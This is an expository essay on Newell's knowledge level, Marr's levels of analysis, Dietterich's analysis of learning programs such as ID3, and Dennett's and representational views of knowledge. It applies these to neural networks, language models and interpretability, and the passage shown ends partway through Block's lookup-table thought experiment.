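# The knowledge level and the implementation level in explaining learned AI systems

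## Newell's distinction between what a system knows and how it works

A knowledge-level description of an intelligent system covers what it knows, what its goals are and what it can do, but leaves out its internal machinery. For example, an observer might predict that a chess program will take a rook because its goal is to win and it knows that the rook is undefended. A programmer could predict the same move by stepping through the program's data and procedures. The two descriptions agree about the move if both are correct, but the observer needs only the board position and some idea of the program's goals, not the code.

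The term "knowledge level" comes from *The Knowledge Level*, an address that Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, gave at Stanford in August 1980. It was the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *AI Magazine* printed the text in 1981 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982.

### The confusion over representation

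In 1980, AI researchers had a fairly exact notion of representation as the data structures that hold a problem or some facts about the world, together with the operations that read and write them. But they used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. Newell thought the field's views on both were unsatisfactory, and he pointed to some signs of this.

One was a habit of treating representation as the source of real intelligence. A popular puzzle of the time asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners. A program that tries every way of laying the dominoes makes no useful progress, but counting colours quickly shows that they can't. Each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. From puzzles like this, people in the field concluded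 that finding the right representation must take a new and different sort of intelligence.

Many researchers, meanwhile, had concluded from the failure of resolution that logic was bad for AI. Resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965, is a single mechanical procedure for proving theorems in first-order logic, and for a while researchers hoped that it would serve as a general method of reasoning. Within about five years it had turned out to be too weak for theorems that people find hard and for tasks such as planning a robot's actions. The failure was in one procedure for drawing conclusions, not in writing facts down in logic. When Ron Brachman and Brian Smith sent researchers in the field a long questionnaire on knowledge representation, the eighty-odd replies showed no consensus on any substantive question.

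Newell's remedy was to separate what a system knows from the structures and processes it uses to act on that knowledge. To make the separation exact, he borrowed a concept from computer engineering.

### Levels of a computer system

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels. The lowest is the device level, which describes electrons and magnetic domains. The next levels up are circuits, logic, and then the program level, which Newell also called the symbol level. Each level has a medium that the system processes, components that process it, laws of composition for combining them, and laws of behaviour that determine what the assembled system does. At the symbol level, the medium consists of symbols and expressions, the components are memories and operations, and the machine behaves by interpreting its instructions in sequence. At the logic level, the medium is strings of bits,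 and the components are registers and the units that work on them.

A programmer can work at the symbol level without understanding transistors. Each level still reduces to the one below it, so an engineer can define every part of a symbol system in terms of registers and bits. But an engineer cannot describe an arbitrary electronic circuit as a system that works in bits, because most circuits contain nothing that behaves like a bit. Newell therefore held that levels are facts about certain machines, not just convenient ways of describing them.

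Newell hypothesized that one more level exists, directly above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium. He meant this as a scientific claim that could turn out to be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew". The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described much the same thing, but as a stance that an observer takes towards a system. Whether the level is real is a separate dispute. The new level breaks the pattern of the others in four ways, which Newell called surprises and which make up most of the theory.

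### Agents, goals and the principle of rationality

A system at the knowledge level is an agent with a body, knowledge and goals. The agent acts on its surroundings through its body, which the theory treats for simplicity as a set of possible actions. Its knowledge only grows, because the agent never loses what it knows. A goal is also a piece of knowledge, but it is about a state of affairs that the agent strives to bring about.

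At the knowledge level, every agent has the same few parts, and the theory offers no way of building a complicated agent out of simpler ones. Two agents in the same situation, with the same means of acting, differ only in what they know and what they want. At every other level, variety of behaviour comes from the many ways of wiring a few kinds of component together.

The law of behaviour at the knowledge level is the principle of rationality: an agent that knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals selects that action. The principle specifies no mechanism and applies to the agent as a whole, whereas at the other levels of a computer system, behaviour arises from the bottom up as each component works on its own input. Newell compared it with Fermat's principle in optics, a global rule that light takes the path of least time, which is compatible with a causal account of how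 light travels. Fermat's principle involves minimising a quantity, but the principle of rationality only connects actions to goals through knowledge and doesn't require the agent to optimise anything.

The principle often fails to pick out one action, so Newell added auxiliary principles. He uses "selecting" an action to mean adding it to a set of candidates. If actions *A*₁ and *A*₂ both lead to goal *G*, both go into the set. If goals *G*₁ and *G*₂ yield different sets, the agent chooses from their intersection, since reaching both goals is better than reaching one. Suppose someone wants to buy coffee and post a letter. If there are three cafés and only one is beside a postbox, this principle selects that café. General goals, such as saving money or effort, narrow the choice in the same way. If the sets do not overlap, the theorist can give the agent preferences between goals. If outcomes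 are uncertain, the theorist can add expected values or a rule for limiting the worst possible loss.

Newell did not think a theorist could extend the list until it settled every case. He admitted that one can write down a complete set of preferences over every combination of circumstances and use it to determine the action. But such a table only restates what the agent will do, and the explanation no longer uses the agent's knowledge of the world.

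Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king condemns his daughter's lover to open one of two identical doors. A tiger is behind one, and a beautiful woman he will have to marry is behind the other. The princess learns which door is which and signals to him. He opens the door she chose, and the story ends without revealing what was behind it. A model that included everything the princess knew would still not predict her signal, because she wants him to live but doesn't want a rival to have him, and nothing guarantees that a higher principle reconciles these goals. She did decide, so something in her settled the matter, but it need not have been additional knowledge.

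The third and most consequential surprise is that a complete knowledge-level description of a system may not determine what it does next, whereas a complete description of a program and its inputs does. Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour, not just odd exceptions, may be explainable only at the symbol level or lower.

### Knowledge as whatever makes the prediction come out

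Newell then defined the medium, knowledge, as "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" such that an observer can compute the agent's behaviour from the law, the principle of rationality. This defines knowledge by its function, without mentioning sentences, memory cells or any other physical thing.

In the definition, an observer credits an agent with knowledge *K* and goals *G*, looks at the agent's surroundings and possible actions, and works out what an agent with *K* and *G* would do. The agent actually contains a symbol system that lets it behave as if it had *K* and *G*. The observer has another symbol system, which may look nothing like the agent's. Neither system contains an object that is *K*. This is the last of the four surprises, because at every lower level one can point to the medium. A bit, for example, is a voltage in a particular register. In practice, the observer can imagine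 having the agent's goals in the agent's surroundings and see which action follows, without a theory of how the agent works inside.

Newell used a chess position to explain why no structure in a system can simply be its knowledge. A strong player knows whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can next move, whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were captured, and so on. An outside observer cannot say in advance where this list ends. Written out in full, the player's knowledge would be an infinite table pairing every goal and situation with an action. A finite agent cannot contain that table, but it can contain a finite structure and processes that generate entries as it needs them.

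By the same reasoning, if an observer credits an agent with a set of logical statements, then on Newell's account the agent knows everything that follows from those statements taken together. This consequence looks absurd, but it follows from the definition. Logicians call such knowledge closed under implication, meaning that an agent that knows *P*, and knows that *P* implies *Q*, also knows *Q*. An observer at the knowledge level has set aside everything about the agent's processing, so they have no basis for saying that its inferences stop at any particular point. Under the principle of rationality, the observer instead assumes that the agent does whatever processing leads to the right action.

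But nobody who has just learned a set of axioms knows all the theorems, and philosophers had largely given up the closure view because such counterexamples are easy to find. Newell accepted the counterexamples and replied that the knowledge level is an approximation. It is good for predicting that people will find their own bedroom, or that someone who knows arithmetic will add a column of figures correctly, but poor for predicting whether people will remember a telephone number they have just looked up or what they will work out from unfamiliar axioms in ten minutes.

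Newell also saw that calling a theory an approximation can excuse any of its failures. His defence was that where the knowledge level could not account for behaviour, AI could explain it with a second theory, the symbol-level models of how programs search for solutions and retrieve what they have stored. I find this persuasive only where those models apply. Without such a theory, an observer can blame a failed prediction on missing knowledge, a mistaken guess about goals or slow processing, with no way to choose between them.

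Newell later loosened this commitment. Answering a reader's questions in an electronic newsletter, AIList Digest (1988), he said that the knowledge level requires neither logic nor closure. Logic is one way to represent an unbounded body of knowledge in a finite object. Another is a model of the situation with rules for changing it. A theorist may also restrict the logic to block some inferences. Newell kept goals, however, because some concept must link knowledge to behaviour, and in his theory goals provide that link.

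### Access and mixed descriptions

Newell summed up the relation between his top two levels, the knowledge level and the symbol level, as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation is a symbol-level system that encodes some knowledge and delivers it in a form that can guide action. Delivering it takes computation, and in every representation some parts of the knowledge take more time or space to reach than others. A knowledge-level description leaves out these time and space requirements.

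The slogan can be used to classify research as well as programs. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, mattered because it captured what expert doctors know, while its method of reasoning was already familiar. Hans Berliner's backgammon program improved radically when it combined its evaluations of positions in a better way, but in Newell's judgement this added nothing to what anyone knew about backgammon.

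The knowledge level is so incomplete that people seldom use it on its own. Everyday psychology adds a few assumptions about processing, such as that people forget, miss remote consequences of what they know, and think less well in a hurry. Engineers also mix the levels when they describe one module of a program as knowing something and passing it on to the next. Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, consisted of modules that its designers called knowledge sources. Such descriptions risk assuming a homunculus, an intelligent agent inside the system whose own intelligence nobody has explained. Newell thought the practice harmless so long as the designer eventually replaces each such description with a symbol-level one, which has already happened in a finished program.

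Newell's vocabulary spread further than his theory. Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years*, found 328 citations of Newell's paper by May 2001 but very little discussion of the concept itself. He also reports a colleague's recollection that Newell regretted that nobody had worked the concept out in technical detail.

### Two programs that add

Two programs might both be built to print the sum of two whole numbers. The table program stores the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The carrying program stores no sums. It works through the columns from right to left, finds each total by counting up, writes its last digit and carries a 1 whenever the total passes 9.

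On single-digit problems, the two programs print the same answer in all 100 cases. An observer at the knowledge level describes them identically, crediting each with the goal of printing the correct sum and with knowledge of the sum of any two digits. From this description, the principle of rationality predicts that both will print 15 for 7 + 8. The programs differ in how they access this knowledge, and so in their running times. The table program needs one look-up whatever the digits are, while the carrying program counts eight steps for 7 + 8 and one for 7 + 1.

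The table has no entry for 47 + 38. Suppose the table program works column by column, writing the full entry for the leftmost column and only the last digit of the entry for the others. Single-digit problems have only a leftmost column, so its answers to those don't change. For 47 + 38, it finds 15 for 7 + 8 and writes 5, then finds 7 for 4 + 3 and prints 75. The carrying program prints 85. On 42 + 36, both print 78. The table program errs exactly when some column other than the leftmost adds up to 10 or more, and its answer is then always too small. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less, so the program is right on random *n*-digit problems with probability 0.55ⁿ⁻¹, which is 55% at two digits, about 9% at five and about 0.5% at ten.

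Newell draws a test for knowledge from the way programmers talk. A program lacks a piece of knowledge if no amount of processing with its current procedures and data could lead to the right action. By that test, the table program does not know that 47 + 38 is 85. The carrying program can also fail, for example if it has one second to add two numbers of a billion digits each. But it would reach the answer with more time, so it has the knowledge and just can't access it within the second.

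An observer can repair the knowledge-level description of the table program by saying that it knows the digit sums but not how to carry. The observer can then correctly predict that the program will fail on 47 + 38, but has to know the procedure to predict that it will display 75 rather than 84 or a blank screen.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr drew a similar distinction at about the same time. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The computational theory covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device represents its input and output, and the procedure that turns one into the other. Hardware implementation covers the physical system that runs the procedure.

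His example is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition rather than multiplication because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether shoppers pay for them in two piles. Together these conditions define addition. The algorithm may be the one taught in school, with carrying. A designer might represent the numbers in decimal or binary. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 and hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. A child with a pencil may run the same algorithm as a machine built from transistors.

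Marr thought that the levels constrain each other only loosely, and that evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. He observed that algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance, as the two adding programs do. He and Tomaso Poggio concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision, but they did not change their theory of what stereo vision computes.

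Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, aligns the knowledge level with Marr's computational theory and the device level with his hardware level. The knowledge level matches computational theory only roughly, because a knowledge-level description needs an agent with goals of its own, while a computational theory of a cash register gives a function and the reason it suits the task without attributing goals to the register. Readers of Marr disagree about what his top level is. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) report that some take it for an idealised competence, some for a sketch of a mechanism with the details missing, and some for a theory that mainly specifies a mathematical function. The competence reading is closest to Newell, who called knowledge a potential for generating action.

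Marr's middle level corresponds fairly well to Newell's symbol level, and Marr's hardware level covers everything below that. Marr uses "implementation" to mean only the hardware, but from here on this report uses "implementation level" for any description of how a system holds and uses its knowledge, whether in terms of algorithms, representations or the numbers inside a network. This includes both of Marr's lower levels, or equivalently Newell's symbol level and everything below it.

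### Neural networks

The wider sense suits neural networks, in which no programmer has laid out any symbols. A neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result on. The units' results for a particular input are called activations. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's output on many examples with the output its makers want, and adjusting the weights a little each time to shrink the difference. The weights then stay fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, trained first to predict text.

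Anyone who has a network's weights can see its whole implementation and compute whatever it will do, but that implementation is close to unreadable. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe this difficulty in Marr's terms. Without further interpretation, all one can say about a trained network's middle level is that its representations are lists of activations and its algorithm is the computation from input to output. This description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works. Interpretability research tries to say more, and its mechanistic branch tries to reverse-engineer networks roughly as one might recover the workings of a compiled program.

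A network that adds correctly may contain something like the table or the carrying procedure, or something no programmer would have thought of. When a knowledge-level explanation of a 1980 program failed, its programmers could read the code to find out why. For a trained network, interpretability researchers have to work out that lower-level account after training.

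## Early analyses of programs that learn

Newell's address dealt with systems that already have their knowledge and left open how an observer should describe a system that is still acquiring it. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, took up this question in *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986) and reworked his answer in a later chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. He concluded that for an important class of learning programs, an observer can state what the program knows now but cannot predict from this what it will learn next.

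### Three definitions

An observer who watches a program briefly will tend to underrate what it knows, because they see only a few of its actions, and the program may have chosen those before working out everything that follows from its knowledge. Dietterich therefore imagines giving the program unlimited time and memory before each action, and ascribes knowledge to it based on what it would then do. He calls this the computational-closure knowledge level. Nobody can run a program forever, but a programmer can often tell from the code whether more time would change the answer. The idea comes from Newell's test for whether a program lacks a piece of knowledge.

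Dietterich then defines a program as learning at the knowledge level if its computational-closure description changes over time. He defines it as predictable at the knowledge level if one can predict its behaviour by applying the principle of rationality to its goals, its knowledge and any new information it receives. His three cases show that a program can have either property without the other.

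### A stacking program, a database and ID3

The first case is explanation-based generalisation, in which a program learns from examples that it could have worked out for itself. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli described such a program, which decides whether one object can safely go on top of another. It starts with a general theory from which it can slowly prove the answer for any pair of objects. If its first example is an object with volume 3 and density 2 on top of one with volume 5 and density 4, the program proves that this is safe, generalises the proof, and stores a rule that *x* can go on *y* if volume times density is smaller for *x* than for *y*. From then on it applies the rule directly and answers faster. With unlimited time, it would have given the same answers before it saw the example, so it has learned nothing at the knowledge level.

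The second case is a database written in Prolog, a programming language in which a user enters facts and rules and then asks questions. The user enters the rule that all men are mortal and the fact that Socrates is a man. When the user asks whether Homer is mortal, Prolog answers "no", which Dietterich reads as "not known". The user then adds that Homer is a man, and the answer becomes "yes". The program's knowledge has grown, and an observer could have predicted the new answer from the old knowledge and the new fact.

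ID3, the third case, is Ross Quinlan's program for sorting objects into classes. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions about an object's features that ends in a label. Suppose every object is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square, and the labels are Pretty and Ugly. The first training example is a small red square labelled Pretty. ID3 then labels everything Pretty, including a large black circle, so an observer credits it with knowing that all objects are pretty. The second example is a large black square labelled Ugly. ID3 now labels red objects Pretty and black objects Ugly, so its label for the large black circle changes to Ugly.

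To predict this change at the knowledge level, an observer would have to combine ID3's existing knowledge that all objects are pretty with the new example, which shows that a certain object is ugly. These contradict each other. The principle of rationality connects knowledge to actions, but it doesn't determine which belief an agent will drop when two conflict, or what it will believe instead. The three features allow eight kinds of object, and 64 ways of labelling them would fit both examples.

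The observer has to look at the symbol level, where ID3 stores its knowledge as a tree and prefers the smallest tree that fits the data. After one example, the smallest tree is a single label. After two, it tests either colour or size, but not shape, since both objects are square. Either tree labels the large black circle Ugly. The two trees give different labels to a large red circle, so to predict ID3's answer there, the observer must also know that it happens to break the tie in favour of colour.

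An observer might try to justify the prediction by crediting ID3 with more knowledge at the start, for example that either all objects are pretty or all are ugly. The first example would then imply that all are pretty, but the second would refute both alternatives. Other starting knowledge would also fail, because a valid deduction remains valid when premises are added. If the starting knowledge and the first example implied that the large black circle is pretty, they would still imply it after the second example, when ID3 labels the circle Ugly.

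Dietterich's 1986 article makes a similar case about AQ11, a program that inferred rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. To present this as deduction, an observer would have to credit AQ11 with prior knowledge of soybeans, and with different prior knowledge for each new subject. In every subject, AQ11 preferred rules with as few alternatives joined by "or" as possible. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference a bias. Dietterich conjectured that no single set of statements about the world could stand in for a bias of this kind. Benjamin Grosof told him of an exception for learners that consider only a finite list of rules. An observer can credit such a learner with knowing that one rule on the list is correct, and each example then eliminates some of the rules. That describes a learner that gives no answer until the remaining rules agree,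 whereas ID3 answers after one example.

Dietterich sorted learning programs into three classes. Symbol-level learning, as in the stacking program, makes a program faster without changing what it knows. Determined knowledge-level learning, as in the Prolog database, adds knowledge that an observer can predict from the input. Non-determined knowledge-level learning, as in ID3, changes a program's knowledge in ways nobody can predict without looking below the knowledge level.

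The classification applied to Newell's own work. He built Soar, a program intended as a basis for general intelligence, with Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird. Soar learns only by chunking. When it gets stuck, it solves a subproblem and stores a new rule summarising the solution. Dietterich pointed out that chunking by itself only speeds up computations that Soar would have made anyway, although with outside input it can also store new facts. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) judged that Soar dealt adequately with knowledge of how to act. They found significant open questions about its knowledge of facts and of its own past, and blamed these mainly on its reliance on chunking alone.

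### What the result covers

Dietterich's negative result is about what a learner will come to believe. Once ID3 has built its tree, an observer can attribute to it the goal of labelling objects correctly and the knowledge that red objects are pretty and black ones ugly. This description predicts the program's answer for all eight kinds of object until another example arrives. Dietterich notes that some such description is always available after the fact, because the observer constructs it from the behaviour.

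A neural network whose weights no longer change is like ID3's finished tree, and the ID3 case gives no reason to avoid describing it by what it knows. Some such description is guaranteed to exist, but the guarantee is of little use because a list of everything the network has done so far would satisfy it. One short sentence describes ID3's tree, but researchers have to find out case by case whether a comparably short description covers a large network, including its behaviour on untried inputs. An observer who has only the training data faces the same problem as with ID3's second example. Many different networks would fit the data, so the observer needs to know about the training procedure to predict which one will result.

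Language models complicate this because a model with fixed weights can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's answers change, so by Dietterich's definition it learns at the knowledge level, provided the observer counts the prompt as input from outside. If the prompt states a fact and the model uses it, the case resembles the Prolog database. If the prompt gives two labelled objects and asks about a third, the model has to go beyond the examples as ID3 did, and the observer needs to know the model's bias. That bias comes from training and lies somewhere in the weights, not in a rule about trees written by a programmer.

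### Plausible reasoning and the learner's environment

Dietterich saw two possible solutions. One was to extend the knowledge level with a theory of plausible reasoning, which would specify what a rational agent should believe when the evidence is inconclusive. Probability theory was the best candidate, but in 1986 he found it hard to see how anyone could assign probabilities without first choosing a vocabulary to describe the possibilities. That vocabulary would belong to the symbol level.

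The ID3 example shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this approach. Suppose the observer credits ID3 with degrees of belief in eight rules. "All objects are pretty" and "all objects are ugly" get 40% each. Six rules that depend on a single feature, such as "red objects are pretty and black ones ugly", share the other 20% equally. The first training example eliminates half of the rules and leaves an 80% probability that the large black circle is pretty. The second leaves only one rule about colour and one about size, and both classify the circle as ugly. The agent can change its answer without contradicting itself because it was never certain of the first one.

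But the observer could pick 40% only by knowing that ID3 is biased toward small trees. An observer who gave equal weight to all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds of object would still put the circle at 50% after the two examples. An agent with those beliefs would never learn anything about kinds of object it had not seen.

Dietterich's other proposal was to stop looking for methods that are rational everywhere and ask in which environments a given method would be rational. A preference for small trees is sensible where one or two features decide most cases. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning expresses this idea mathematically. It assumes that the correct rule belongs to some limited class and requires a learner to find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly right. The drawback is that a method suited to one environment may do badly in another.

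Later work in cognitive science combined the two. In rational analysis, a researcher asks what problem the environment poses, works out the ideal solution, and uses it to predict behaviour. The ideal solution is often Bayesian, meaning it starts from prior probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. The researcher can base the priors on facts about the environment, without having to read them off the program's internals.

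Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply this approach to language models, using Marr's levels. They start from the problem developers train a model to solve, predicting text, which suggests that a model will do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They cite experiments on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words.

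An observer would predict that gap by crediting GPT-4 with expectations about text, but not by crediting it with knowing how to count letters. Yet GPT-4 also departed from the Bayesian ideal, since the probabilities it gave for related events systematically broke rules such as P(*A*) + P(*B*) = P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* or *B*). Ku and colleagues treat such departures as behaviour to explain at a lower level. Like Newell's appeal to approximation, this explains nothing until someone supplies the lower-level account.

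Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe a Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning in which the fixed weights represent a probability distribution over tasks and the prompt narrows it down. They illustrate how a bias might get into the weights with a network that practises on many small sorting problems. If the right answer always depends on shape, the network should come to favour shape in a new problem, and likewise for colour. This would be the kind of bias that Dietterich could not find for AQ11, one that an observer can state as an expectation about the world and trace to the learner's experience. But a distribution that a researcher fits to a model's answers is still only ascribed to the model, and its value depends on whether it predicts answers to new questions.

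Griffiths and colleagues also warn against inferring a system's mechanism from its behaviour. A system whose answers fit logic or Bayesian inference need not contain logical formulas or apply Bayes' rule. They suggest that neural networks trained on language, code and mathematics closely approximate these symbolic systems by other means. The symbolic system would then explain what problem the network solves but not how.

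### Knowledge without sentences inside the machine

Two formal treatments from the 1980s separated a machine's knowledge from any sentences stored in it. Hector Levesque, in *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), characterised a knowledge base by what a user can tell it and ask it, regardless of the structures it uses internally. One can picture the knowledge base as the set of all situations consistent with its information. TELL removes the situations in which a new statement is false. ASK returns "yes" if a statement is true in every situation that remains.

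If a user tells a knowledge base that either Homer or Hesiod wrote a certain poem, the base knows that one of them did, but not which one. Levesque extended the language so that a user can also ask about the base's own knowledge, such as whether it knows who wrote the poem. Two machines have the same knowledge if they give the same answers after the same series of TELL operations, even if one stores sentences and the other stores a table. The Prolog session fits this scheme well. ID3 does not, because a base that has ruled out every situation except those in which all objects are pretty has no situations left once a user tells it about an ugly object.

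TELL and ASK still require someone to enter sentences and get answers. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, dropped that requirement too. His approach, situated automata, defines knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. A machine in state *v* knows that *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state *v*. If a thermostat's switch is closed only when the room is below 18 degrees, then a thermostat with a closed switch knows, in this sense, that the room is below 18 degrees. Rosenschein contrasted this with the usual conception, in which a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from sentences it stores. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used the idea of situated automata to design agents. The designer specifies an agent in a logic of knowledge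 and compiles the specification into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions and acts within a provable time limit.

On this definition, Newell's claim that an agent knows everything its knowledge implies no longer looks absurd. If *p* is true whenever the switch is closed, then so is everything that follows from *p*, and the machine doesn't have to compute any of it. But the definition doesn't allow for false beliefs, so ID3's early conclusion that all objects are pretty would not count as knowledge. What counts as knowledge also depends on which situations the analyst treats as possible. If a damaged wire can close the thermostat's switch, the closed switch carries only the knowledge that the room is cold or the wire is damaged. Similarly, a neural network's activations might match some fact on every training example but not elsewhere.

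### The observer's part in the description

Because the analyst makes such choices, one can object that the knowledge belongs to the analyst's description and not to the machine. William Clancey, a researcher on expert systems, made this objection in the late 1980s. He argued that a knowledge-level description is an observer's account of how a system and its surroundings interact over time, and that treating the description as an account of something inside the system is a mistake.

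Parts of Dietterich's analysis support Clancey. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could play perfectly given unlimited time. By the computational-closure definition, a beginner who knows the rules therefore already knows everything about the game, and a grandmaster's years of study add no knowledge. Dietterich found this unsatisfying and divided the grandmaster into two systems, one that knows the rules and one that stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The second system gains knowledge through study, although the whole player does not. Whether study adds knowledge therefore depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

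The observer also has some freedom in choosing which goals and beliefs to ascribe. In Dietterich's example, an agent called Garfield opens a refrigerator and eats everything in it. He may want food, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. The second explanation fits everything Garfield did, but observers reject it because it conflicts with what they know.

Newell could accept much of this, since he defines knowledge as something an observer ascribes. He could reply that observers choose the description but not whether its predictions come true. If Garfield then crosses the room to eat a plate of lasagne, this is predicted by the explanation that he wants food, but not by the explanation that he fears an explosion. More observation can therefore separate these two explanations, though later proofs about recovering goals from behaviour show that it cannot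 separate every rival pair. Once the observer has drawn the boundary inside the chess player, it is also a matter of fact whether the stored patterns have changed the judgements that come out.

Kirsh (1983) had taken a bolder position before Clancey wrote. In *Representation and Rationality*, he rejected the view that knowledge is relative to an observer and argued that states of knowledge could prove as robust as any states that science posits. He expected knowledge-level research to work best on tightly structured tasks such as vision, where the task limits what a successful system must know. He doubted that it would work for deliberation, where almost anything might become relevant. Many of the tasks people give to language models are open-ended in this way.

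## What would make it true that a network knows or wants something

Kirsh's realism and Clancey's objection to it both leave open how to check a particular claim, such as that a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France. Checking it requires a condition that would make the claim true. Dennett's condition is that ascribing the knowledge predicts what the system does. Representational theories require a structure inside the system that stands for the fact and helps produce the behaviour. Newell's view lies between the two.

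### Prediction and real patterns

Dennett's own example was also a chess computer. An opponent can predict its moves by treating it as a rational player that wants to win, rather than by examining its circuits or program. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. As Young and West (2018) describe it in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, the observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett (1991) estimated in *Real Patterns* that even in chess, this method usually rules out only ninety per cent of the legal moves.

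On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs to the extent that this method works on it. When critics asked whether that makes beliefs real or merely useful, he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but physicists have good reason to use the concept. He contrasted it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined but has no scientific use.

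Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real relies on data compression. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but the rule is much shorter. If random noise flips some of the dots, the sender can transmit the rule and a list of exceptions. By the standard formula from information theory, the list takes about 73 bits if noise flips 1% of the dots and about 730 bits if it flips 25%. At 50%, the list is as long as the full listing, so the pattern is gone. Beliefs and desires pass the test because they summarise behaviour that would otherwise take an enormous amount of physical detail to describe.

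Dennett called this position mild realism. Jerry Fodor held the stronger view that beliefs are formulas written in the brain in a language of thought. Richard Rorty thought the patterns existed only in the observer's interpretation, and Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist. Millhouse (2021) found it unclear how much realism Dennett's account commits him to, and proposed a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. A system passes if a short program can do the interpreting faithfully.

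Whether a network's behaviour has a short description is an empirical question, and some researchers doubt that it does. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They are more hopeful about language. In their view, many of the structures that linguists describe are real patterns, because these structures have helped researchers understand the behaviour of both brains and language models. That supports short descriptions of a model's grammar, but a model could have a regular grammar and still have no settled beliefs.

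### Newell's comparison with Dennett

Newell judged that he and Dennett were trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same part in both theories. Newell traced to Franz Brentano the older doctrine that seeing a system as physical rules out crediting it with beliefs and desires, and he approved of Dennett's break with it. But he noted that Dennett gave no technical analysis of intentions, did not work out how they reduce to the level below, and treated the levels as dependent on the observer.

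Newell thought the knowledge level was real, like a computer's other levels. Young and West read him as a pragmatist who closely connects the reality of a general concept to its practical effects. They conclude that whether the knowledge level is real depends on context, so a system might have a knowledge level in some conditions but not in others.

The two theories also differ over evidence. For Dennett, successful prediction is enough. Newell observed that when programmers say a program did something because it knew a fact, they also mean that some structure in the program holds the fact and that this structure helped to select the action in accordance with the principle of rationality. Dennett's 1991 paper narrowed the gap, since his patterns exist even if nobody notices them. But they are patterns in behaviour, and Newell also wanted an account of what produces the behaviour.

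### Structures that carry content

Newell conceded that the knowledge level assumes that a machine's states can be about things outside it. Theories of representation try to explain how. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define a representation as a component whose function is to encode information about something external and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. They distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to confuse what a network represents with where it represents it.

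The harder problem is explaining why a vehicle has one content rather than another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two principles behind most theories. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so a unit that becomes active when the network sees cats represents cats. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it does, so if amplifying the unit makes the network talk about cats, that is evidence that the unit represents cats. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle handles those better but often leaves several interpretations open, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

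### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a case in which these positions lead to different conclusions. Programmers list every sensible conversation of up to an hour. The machine answers each remark by finding the conversation so far in the list and printing the next line. It could say that Paris is the capital of France however anyone phrases the question, and give good directions to people who want to visit the French capital.

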